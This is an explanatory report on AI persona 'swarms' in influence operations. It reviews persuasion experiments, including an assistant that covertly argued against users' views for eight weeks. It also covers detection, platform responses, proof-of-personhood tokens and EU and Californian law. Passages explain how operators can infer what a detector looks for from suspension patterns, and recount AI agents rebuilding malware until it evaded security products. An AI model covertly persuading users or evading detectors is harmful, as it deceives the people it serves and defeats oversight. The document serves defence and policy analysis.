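Personalisation added surprisingly little, given how often warnings about AI propaganda mention it. Training mattered more, raising the effect of a small open-weight model from about six points to nine, the same as a much larger commercial model.

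The most persuasive strategy was to supply many facts and arguments, but it reduced accuracy. With that instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. Falsehood itself didn't seem to increase persuasion, because explicitly telling one model to invent information produced no significant gain.

A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed between 36% and 42% of the original change. At that rate, about four points of a ten-point shift would remain.

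Other experiments measured actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions after talking to a model. A persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The versions of the conversation that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, but the studies compared only 15 and 8 versions, so they could have missed a moderate correlation between the two effects.

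The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. An opinion poll could therefore miss a campaign that persuades nobody but gets existing supporters to act. In the port debate, an investigator would need to look at petition signatures and meeting attendance as well as opinions.

### Paid participants and people scrolling past

These experiments measure what happens once a person has agreed to a conversation. Participants were paid, had few distractions and usually heard only one side. A resident who scrolls past a persona's reply hasn't agreed to a conversation, may not finish the first sentence, and can see other people arguing against it.

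Message length also matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, but they wrote 294 words per reply and the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers restricted a model to about 51 words per message and made it reply at a human pace, it only matched debaters who had received extra coaching. Those debaters still moved people by 9.7 points, so short messages can persuade. But the restricted model had more than six exchanges with each person, far more than a single reply under a stranger's post.

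The clearest test of persuasion during ordinary chatbot use is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited 3,160 American voters, who spent four weeks getting used to a general-purpose assistant. For the next eight weeks, some of them had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. At the end, some of the people with an ordinary assistant had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

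| Treatment | Effect in standard deviations | Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The hidden effect was about a tenth as large as the open one and barely distinguishable from zero. Eady and colleagues could easily have missed an effect that small, because for most attitude measures they could rule out only relationships larger than 0.2 standard deviations.

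A lack of opportunities explains part of the result. The assistant raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered it, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about economics. But the effect was small even among people who did encounter it. Being assigned the hidden version raised the share of people who heard its argument by 51 percentage points, so the estimated effect on those people is

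0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations,

which is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Velez and colleagues suggest that a brief mention during a conversation about something else is simply a weak form of persuasion. Participants with the hidden version were also slightly more likely to feel that the assistant was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

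Only some of this applies to social media personas. A persona may have less trouble finding openings, because it can join a thread where people are already arguing about the port, while an assistant has to wait for its user to raise a suitable subject. Passing mentions are probably still weak when a persona makes them, since most people who see its reply will never answer it.

An invented calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the port personas reach 2,000 of the 9,900 honest accounts. Forty people have a long conversation and move by 9.4 points, as in the average experiment, while the other 1,960 scroll past and move by 0.2 points. The average change across all honest accounts is

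(40 × 9.4 + 1,960 × 0.2) / 9,900 ≈ 0.08 points.

Scrolling past contributes slightly more to the total here than conversation does, although it barely changes each person's opinion. If its effect were one point instead of 0.2, the total would triple to about 0.24. A forecast for the whole city therefore depends heavily on the effect of a brief glance, which experiments with long conversations don't measure.

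### A simulated election with seven million bot posts

Capture the Narrative, the Australian student contest, let researchers watch many competing campaigns at once. Vassar and colleagues alternately assigned teams to one of two fictional presidential candidates and allowed each team up to 40 bots and one account run by people. The bots' posts made up about 60% of all content on the platform.

Each AI voter had a profile of 40 traits, such as age, job and political leaning. After a voter read a post, a probabilistic rule determined whether its opinions changed. When an opinion changed, every team whose posts the voter had read since its last update received credit, so the scores can't show which post caused the change.

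The paper gives no figure for how far the simulated vote moved. Any figure would be hard to interpret, because both candidates had about the same number of teams and the paper describes no comparison election without bots. The posting volume is also unrealistic. Seven million posts in four weeks is about 63 a day for each of the 4,000 voters, who had no real jobs or families to limit their time on the site.

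Vassar and colleagues measured effects only on the students. Surveys of 256 students before the contest and 83 afterwards found no increase in confidence in spotting bots. Students also reported less guilt and regret about spreading misinformation after the contest than before it. The exercise is good evidence that students with some programming experience can run many bots, but very weak evidence about how real voters respond.

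### Whether many voices persuade better than one

Schroeder and colleagues worry more about false consensus than about a single brilliant argument. They expect swarms to make it look as if many independent people agree, and argue that people update their opinions based more on what their peers seem to think than on evidence. A swarm could therefore change opinions even if each message is quite unpersuasive on its own.

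The mechanism depends on people mistaking one source for many. Suppose a resident starts out thinking it equally likely that most neighbours support the port or oppose it, and that each supportive comment makes majority support 1.2 times as likely relative to majority opposition. One comment moves the odds to 1.2 to 1, or about 55%. Twenty independent comments would move them to

1.2²⁰ ≈ 38 to 1,

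or about 97%. If one operator wrote all twenty, they contain almost no information about the neighbours. Real people don't multiply odds in their heads, but they can make the same mistake less precisely.

The conversation experiments can't test this idea, because each person talked to only one model. Simulations such as *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* involve many voices, but simulated people may be more or less easily swayed by a crowd than real people. In *IO Factory* and Capture the Narrative, the researchers also wrote the rules for how beliefs change, so the results partly reflect their assumptions.

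The 2016 study comes closer in one respect, because real people received posts from many accounts that posed as separate Americans. It found no detectable change in their views, which is some evidence against a large effect. But the researchers counted posts and didn't ask whether people thought an opinion had become more common. The posts were also a small part of most feeds, whereas 100 personas could make up much of a local discussion.

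In a better test, researchers would show real people the same arguments, either from one account or from twenty that appear unconnected, then ask what they think of the port and how many of their neighbours they believe support it. The second question matters because a false majority might lead opponents to stay quiet without changing their minds, and a survey of people's own opinions would not detect that.

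### Did labour or attention limit earlier campaigns?

Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI can help overcome the limits that human labour placed on earlier campaigns. The persuasion experiments support part of this, since a model can now match or beat skilled people in a text conversation, and even a small open-weight model can be made quite persuasive. Holding 1,000 nine-minute conversations would take 150 hours of staff time, but software could hold them all at once.

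Another finding from 2016 favours their argument. Just 1% of the Russian accounts produced 89% of the exposures. If most personas fail and a few do extremely well, an operator who can create and revise personas cheaply has more chances to find a successful one.

The opposing view is that attention and distribution are still the main constraint. Those 1,000 conversations also take 150 hours of residents' time, which AI doesn't reduce. According to both the 2025 experiments and the petition study, the difficulty of getting people to engage is a likely bottleneck outside a paid survey. Velez and colleagues then found that a model that was very persuasive when people gave it their attention had a much smaller effect in ordinary use.

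Recent operations mostly fit this view too. In Anthropic's cases, operations reached the most real people through state media outlets that already had audiences, and Dark Clark, which OpenAI rated Category Five, relied heavily on people. If posts had cost less to produce in 2016, the same strong Republicans might simply have seen more of them.

The two positions are partly compatible, because adaptation could also help an operator win attention. A relevant reply in a busy thread reaches people who are already reading it, and a persona that spends months in a small community may earn more trust than a stranger. The field experiment doesn't test either possibility, and the 2016 study covers accounts run by people. So far, the evidence that attention limits persuasion comes from real campaigns and ordinary use, while the evidence that adaptation overcomes this limit comes mostly from simulations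 and paid conversations. Attention therefore looks like the more important constraint for most operations.

An investigator can learn a lot about a particular case by finding out where the real audience came from. If a local newspaper quoted the retired crane driver, or a popular councillor shared his posts, that is probably better evidence of the operation's influence than the number of messages its software wrote.

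## Choosing a response and limiting harm to real users

If a campaign has reached few people, investigators have time to collect better evidence before anyone acts. They should do so, because any action against the port personas will also affect some real residents whom investigators have mistaken for personas.

### Six responses and the evidence each one needs

A platform can watch an account, show its posts to fewer people, label it, ask its owner to prove they are a person, or suspend it. Platforms, researchers and newspapers can also publish what they find. The thresholds below are judgements based on how much harm a mistake would do, and a platform could reasonably set them higher or lower.

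| Response | Evidence it needs | Cost when wrong | How an appeal should work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | One weak sign, such as a classifier's flag | Some loss of privacy, and staff time | The platform deletes its notes after a fixed period, and an outside auditor checks that it does |
| Reduce distribution | Two signs that are unlikely to share the same mistake | A resident loses an audience and may never learn why | The platform tells the user, and the limit ends after two weeks unless a reviewer renews it |
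| Label | Direct evidence for the exact words on the label | Readers distrust everything the person posts | The label comes off during a credible appeal, and a correction goes to people who saw it |
| Require verification | Serious doubt that a separate person owns the account | People who have no documents, or dare not show them, fall silent | The user can choose another kind of proof, and a reviewer can waive the demand |
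| Suspend | Strong evidence of a false identity or common control, checked by a person | A resident loses their voice, contacts and past posts | A new reviewer sees all the evidence and can restore everything, including followers |
| Publish | Separate evidence for each claim | Lasting damage to a reputation, and wider distrust | Anyone named can reply beforehand, and a correction is as prominent as the original |

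The order isn't strict. A demand for documents can do a dissident more harm than a suspension, while a report that names no accounts may harm nobody. A platform can easily overuse a seemingly mild response like reducing distribution, because people can't contest a limit they don't know about.

Operators can appeal too, and a model can write a moving appeal in seconds. A reviewer should therefore give more weight to new evidence than to how convincing the appeal sounds. Instead of having to send in his passport, the retired crane driver could name a former colleague whom the platform can contact independently.

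Counting successful appeals underestimates how many suspensions were mistakes. Suppose a platform suspends all 585 accounts that the classifier in the port example flagged, 495 of which belong to honest users. If 40% of those users appeal and win, the platform restores 198 accounts. It has then reversed 34% of its suspensions, although 85% were mistakes. To estimate how many mistakes remain, the platform would have to review a random sample of the suspensions that nobody appealed.

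### What a suspension tells the operator

An operator who sees which personas survive can look for whatever the suspended ones had in common. Suppose half of the 100 port personas share a trait, such as the month of their creation, and the platform suspends five accounts, all from that half. If the trait had nothing to do with the suspensions, the chance of this would be

C(50, 5) / C(100, 5) ≈ 2.8%,

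where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k accounts from n. An operator who compares 30 such traits would expect roughly one match by luck, so five suspensions give only a hint. After 20 suspensions from the same half, the chance falls to about 1 in 11 million. A platform that removes accounts a few at a time can thus reveal what its detector looks for.

Anthropic describes a case of this problem in computer security, in which a Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware. If so, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around detections faster than defenders can develop them.

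The parallel with personas is imperfect. A rebuilt program can be used immediately, but a replacement persona has no history or followers. A suspension is also a less reliable signal than a malware alert, since platforms suspend accounts for many reasons.

Honest users need to know why they lost an account, but the same explanation helps an operator. A reasonable compromise is to name the rule and the disputed claim, such as the crane driver's work history, and to show the technical evidence only to an independent reviewer. Schroeder and colleagues want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for signs of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and to have a process for handling mistakes. But disclosing an unconfirmed flag immediately could warn the operator before the platform has found the other accounts, or publicly accuse a resident on weak evidence.

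### Removing accounts immediately or all together

Instead of removing accounts piecemeal, a platform can wait, map the network and remove as much of it as possible at once. The operator then has few surviving accounts to compare, but residents keep seeing the posts in the meantime.

Suppose the platform has found 40 of the 100 personas and could find 90 by waiting three weeks. Each persona gets 50 views a day from real people. The table shows the total views under each approach, assuming the platform catches no more accounts afterwards.

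| Period | Remove 40 now | Remove 90 after 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 days | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| 90 days, if the operator gives up on the removed accounts | 270,000 | 139,500 |
| 90 days, if the operator replaces them within 14 days | 422,000 | 387,000 |

Removing the accounts immediately is better if the city votes on the port in ten days. Over three months, waiting is much better if the operator can't replace the accounts, and only slightly better if it can. How quickly the operator can replace the accounts therefore matters about as much as when they are removed.

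Some harms need an immediate response. Schroeder and colleagues warn that the victim of a synthetic harassment campaign may withdraw from public life before a monitoring team works out what is happening. A persona that impersonates a real person to obtain private messages, as the cloned Telegram account did, also calls for immediate action. In less urgent cases, a platform can show the cluster's posts to fewer people while it investigates, though the operator may notice the drop in views.

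There is little direct evidence on which approach works better. A takedown report lists what a company removed, but it can't show what would have happened under the other approach. Two Six Technologies found that operators reuse old accounts for new campaigns, so any accounts a takedown misses could stay useful to them. Reddit's filters hid the posts of most of the University of Zurich researchers' accounts, but the public record doesn't show whether the researchers changed anything in response.

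A platform that finds many unrelated networks could test whether it is better to remove them immediately or map them first. It would exclude any network that threatens someone, assign the rest at random to one approach or the other, and record how soon each operator returned and how many people each network reached. The test would take years if the platform found few networks and returning operators were hard to recognise.

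### The defences proposed in *Science*

Schroeder and colleagues accept that no technical defence will stop every swarm. They aim to make swarms more expensive to run and easier to discover.

The first line of defence is continuous monitoring. Detectors scan live traffic for accounts whose activity seems too similar to be independent. They flag accounts by behaviour, so nobody has to decide what is true. But most debates are honest, so many of the alarms would be false. An alarm should therefore lead to an investigation, not an automatic penalty.

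Public audits would show whether the monitoring works. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's rulebook for online platforms, already requires a slower version. Scott and Jahangir (2026) explain in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that large platforms publish yearly risk assessments along with reports by outside auditors. The documents are so long and legalistic that Scott and Jahangir built an AI tool to search them. Such reports have also been hard to obtain. In *Case 1746/2024/MIG* (2026), the European Ombudsman found maladministration after the European Commission refused public access to one platform's risk assessment for 2023.

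A useful audit would hand-check random samples of both flagged and unflagged accounts and publish the error rates by language and political side. It could do this without revealing which traits the detector uses. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that platforms will volunteer for audits, because fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. They also warn that governments could use a badly designed mandate to punish platforms selectively. They suggest removing noncompliant platforms from app stores or advertising markets, but whoever controls that penalty could abuse it too.

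Schroeder and colleagues also propose optional "AI shields", which would label posts that probably come from a swarm and let users hide them or see them less often. Scoring the posts on the user's own device would protect privacy. Users' feedback could then feed a shared warning system, but they concede that a swarm could approve its own posts and report its opponents. In the port debate, if 1% of the 9,900 honest accounts send reports, the 100 personas can outnumber those 99 accounts by all sending reports too. A shield would be safer if it showed checkable facts, such as an account's age, instead of a judgment about its owner.

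Simulations would let defenders test a detector against tactics that nobody has used yet. Schroeder and colleagues go too far, though, in saying that simulation "may be the only reliable window" into how swarms behave. AI companies can sometimes read an operator's actual instructions, and current simulations are less realistic than the claim implies. For example, the posts in Antonakaki and Ioannidis's simulated Telegram are too uniform. A better test is to hide simulated campaigns in a copy of real data, as they did in their main experiment, but this still covers only the campaigns that researchers have thought of.

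An "AI Influence Observatory" would connect universities, non-governmental organisations and international bodies that investigate influence operations. It would standardise evidence, give approved researchers a protected place to analyse data, and publish verified incident reports that regulators could act on. Companies already exchange tips. Information from OpenAI, for example, led Anthropic to the Kenyan tweets. A common format is therefore a realistic first step, and it could record automation, coordination, sponsorship, adaptation and effect separately, with the evidence for each. The proposed international body for severe cases would be harder to set up because it needs the agreement of governments, some of which may be running operations themselves.

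Of the proposals, removing revenue depends least on identifying the operator. Platforms would pay nothing for content spread by malicious swarms, ignore fake engagement when ranking posts, and publish audited figures for bot traffic. Withholding payment won't hurt a state agency or a company whose client pays it directly. Ignoring fake likes could hurt both, since they rely on them to make posts look popular, but the platform must first recognise the likes as fake. To limit the harm from mistakes, the platform could hold disputed payments until the appeal ends.

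Schroeder and colleagues suggest using openly labelled AI agents to answer a verified campaign, but call this "perhaps the most perilous countermeasure". A government could turn such agents against its critics, so the researchers would allow them only under independent oversight and public rules. For the port, a single correction on the city's own page would be much less risky.

### Proving that a person owns an account

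Proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to a real person and, in stronger versions, that nobody holds more than a set number of accounts. It could make a majority harder to fake, because one operator would have to recruit 100 people to pose as 100 residents.

Such proof doesn't have to reveal a name. One method is the blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in the early 1980s. An issuer, such as a post office, has a secret number d and publishes a matching number e. The process works like this:

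1. A resident shows the issuer an identity document. The issuer records that she has used her one token for this platform.
2. Her phone picks two random numbers, t and r. It sends the issuer t × rᵉ, which hides t.
3. The issuer raises this to the power d and returns the result, which equals tᵈ × r.
4. The phone divides by r, leaving tᵈ, which is a valid signature on t.
5. The platform checks the signature with e and refuses any token that someone has already used.

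All the numbers are remainders after division by a large public number, and real systems add further protections. The issuer knows who received a token and the platform knows which account used it, but neither can link the person to the account. This protection is weaker if only three people collect tokens on a given day, because the timing may reveal which accounts are theirs.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) take a similar approach to age checks. The EDPB, which coordinates the EU's data protection authorities, advises platforms to avoid methods that unambiguously identify users and not to store their age permanently. A personhood check could follow the same principle by telling the platform only whether someone has passed.

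Making tokens anonymous doesn't help people who can't get one. Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people online have no identification and that biometric checks create privacy risks. A platform could accept tokens from several issuers or let existing members vouch for newcomers, but operators could also exploit these easier routes.

Tokens can also endanger dissidents, because a hostile government that issues them will know who asked for one, even if nobody can link a token to an account. It could also issue as many tokens as it liked to its own personas. A platform would therefore have to decide which issuers to trust, and rejecting a government's tokens would shut out its honest citizens as well.

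An operator can also hijack or rent verified accounts. Schroeder and colleagues suggest periodic checks, which would help the rightful owner of a hijacked account but not stop someone from renting theirs out. If owners charged €20 a month per account, 100 accounts would cost the port operator €2,000 a month, which might deter a hobbyist but probably not a construction company. Schroeder and colleagues also suggest symbolic subscription fees. At €1 a month per account, the port personas would cost only €100 a month, while a network of 100,000 scripted bots would cost €100,000.

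Someone who passes a proof-of-personhood check can still let a model write every post, and the Internet Research Agency's staff would have passed any such check. The check also makes wrongful suspensions worse, because if each person can get only one token, a wrongly suspended user can't open another account.

A platform could reduce most of these harms by making verification optional and leaving unverified posts visible. It could then count only verified accounts when it shows how many people liked a post or voted in a poll. Fake likes would no longer create a false majority, and dissidents could still post without being verified.

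### The law in December 2026

**The EU AI Act.** The disclosure duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed only one of them, the duty to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can read. The delay applied to providers of systems already on the market and ended on 2 December 2026.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) offer a non-binding interpretation of these duties. The provider, meaning the organisation that develops a system and puts it into service, must tell people that they are interacting with AI. The guidelines list AI bots on social networks among the systems covered, and say that agents must also disclose on whose behalf they act. A lawful port persona would have to say that it was an AI working for the construction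 company, which would defeat its purpose.

Organisations that use AI to publish text informing the public on matters of public interest have a separate duty to label it, unless a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility. For this exception to apply, the reviewer must at least check the facts, and the responsible person or organisation should be publicly identifiable. People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes are exempt, so a missing label on a resident's AI-written post is not a sign of wrongdoing.

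The rules apply to operators outside the EU who foresee that people in the EU will see their output. Open-source systems aren't exempt, but a developer that releases only a model falls outside Article 50. An operator who builds personas on an open-weight model may therefore count as the provider. However, the definition of a provider refers to systems put into service under the provider's own name or trademark, which fits poorly with an operator who hides its name.

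Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies. A small agency with a turnover of €5 million could be fined at most €150,000. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national authority.

The AI Act doesn't stop an operator that ignores the law, stays anonymous and works from a country that won't cooperate. It is more useful against an operator that investigators can identify and authorities can reach, such as an advertising agency in France. Platforms that only host the posts aren't liable under the Act, though they may have duties under other laws.

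The DSA gives researchers two routes to platform data. According to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, researchers apply directly to a platform for public data. For other data, they need a national regulator to approve them as "vetted researchers". This second route has been available since 29 October 2025, according to RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026).

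That route is restricted and slow. According to the European Commission's *FAQs DSA data access researchers* (2025), vetted researchers must belong to a research institution, study systemic risks or the measures against them, and publish their results free of charge. A newspaper would therefore need a university partner. Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver* puts the maximum duration of the process at 175 working days, or close to nine months, and the city may have built the port by then.

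Regulators had received 49 applications from researchers for data access by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Goanta and Iamnitchi describe their own failed request in *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). Most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland. The Irish regulator had not yet used its power to request data, according to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, which the law firm Matheson wrote after February 2026.

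An operator can't block this access by ignoring the law, because the duty falls on the platform. The Commission has already fined X while enforcing researchers' access to public data. Access produces evidence, usually long after the event, but it doesn't remove accounts. Researchers outside the EU may have even less access. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that X ended free research access in 2023 and that Meta closed its CrowdTangle research tool the following year.

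**California's bot law.** California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it illegal to use a bot to mislead someone in the state about its artificial identity, but only if whoever uses the bot intends to deceive that person about the content of the message in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote in an election. Clearly disclosing that the account is a bot removes liability.

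California's bot law defines a bot as an account where "all or substantially all" activity is not the result of a person, according to Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019). An operator might avoid the law by having staff approve each post. The port personas might also fall outside it if the city council decides without a public vote. The law exempts platforms, so someone would have to identify the operator and prove intent.

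The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), a bill to amend the law, stalled in committee in August 2025. Its *Assembly Bill No. 1609* (2026), a bill on customer service chatbots that the governor signed on 28 September 2026, still describes the bot rule as existing law.

### False accusations and the cost of publicity

Schroeder and colleagues warn that people can discredit opponents by falsely accusing them of being bots. If a councillor dismisses critics of the port as AI personas, a fisherman among them can't easily prove that he is a real person. His fluent English, new account and strong views may all count against him, and an angry denial looks like something a persona would write.

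A personhood token could help an accused user show that he is a real person, but not that he is unpaid. The burden of proof should stay with the accuser, who should say whether the charge is automation, coordination or a hidden sponsor and give evidence for it. Moderators could ask users to report suspicions privately, as long as the forum still allows open discussion of confirmed cases.

Accurate public reports of an influence operation can also do harm. Schroeder and colleagues write that some operators may welcome exposure because it spreads confusion, and Eady and colleagues suggest that the 2016 Russian campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. Suppose the port personas reached 2,000 residents and a front-page story about them reaches 50,000. If the story makes 5% of its readers doubt that their neighbours' posts are real, that is 2,500 people,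 more than the personas reached.

These figures are invented. Secrecy also has drawbacks, because other platforms can't look for a network they haven't heard about, and residents who learn later that the city kept quiet may trust it less. An investigator could share the technical evidence with platforms and researchers immediately and match the public announcement to the campaign's reach. If only 2,000 people saw the posts, the platform could notify them directly. If a local newspaper has already quoted the retired crane driver, it should run a correction.

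A public report should put its estimate of the real audience next to the number of fake accounts, preferably in the headline. The headline "100 fake accounts reached about 2,000 residents, with no evidence that they changed the debate" is less exciting than "AI swarm invades port vote" and gives residents less reason to suspect one another.
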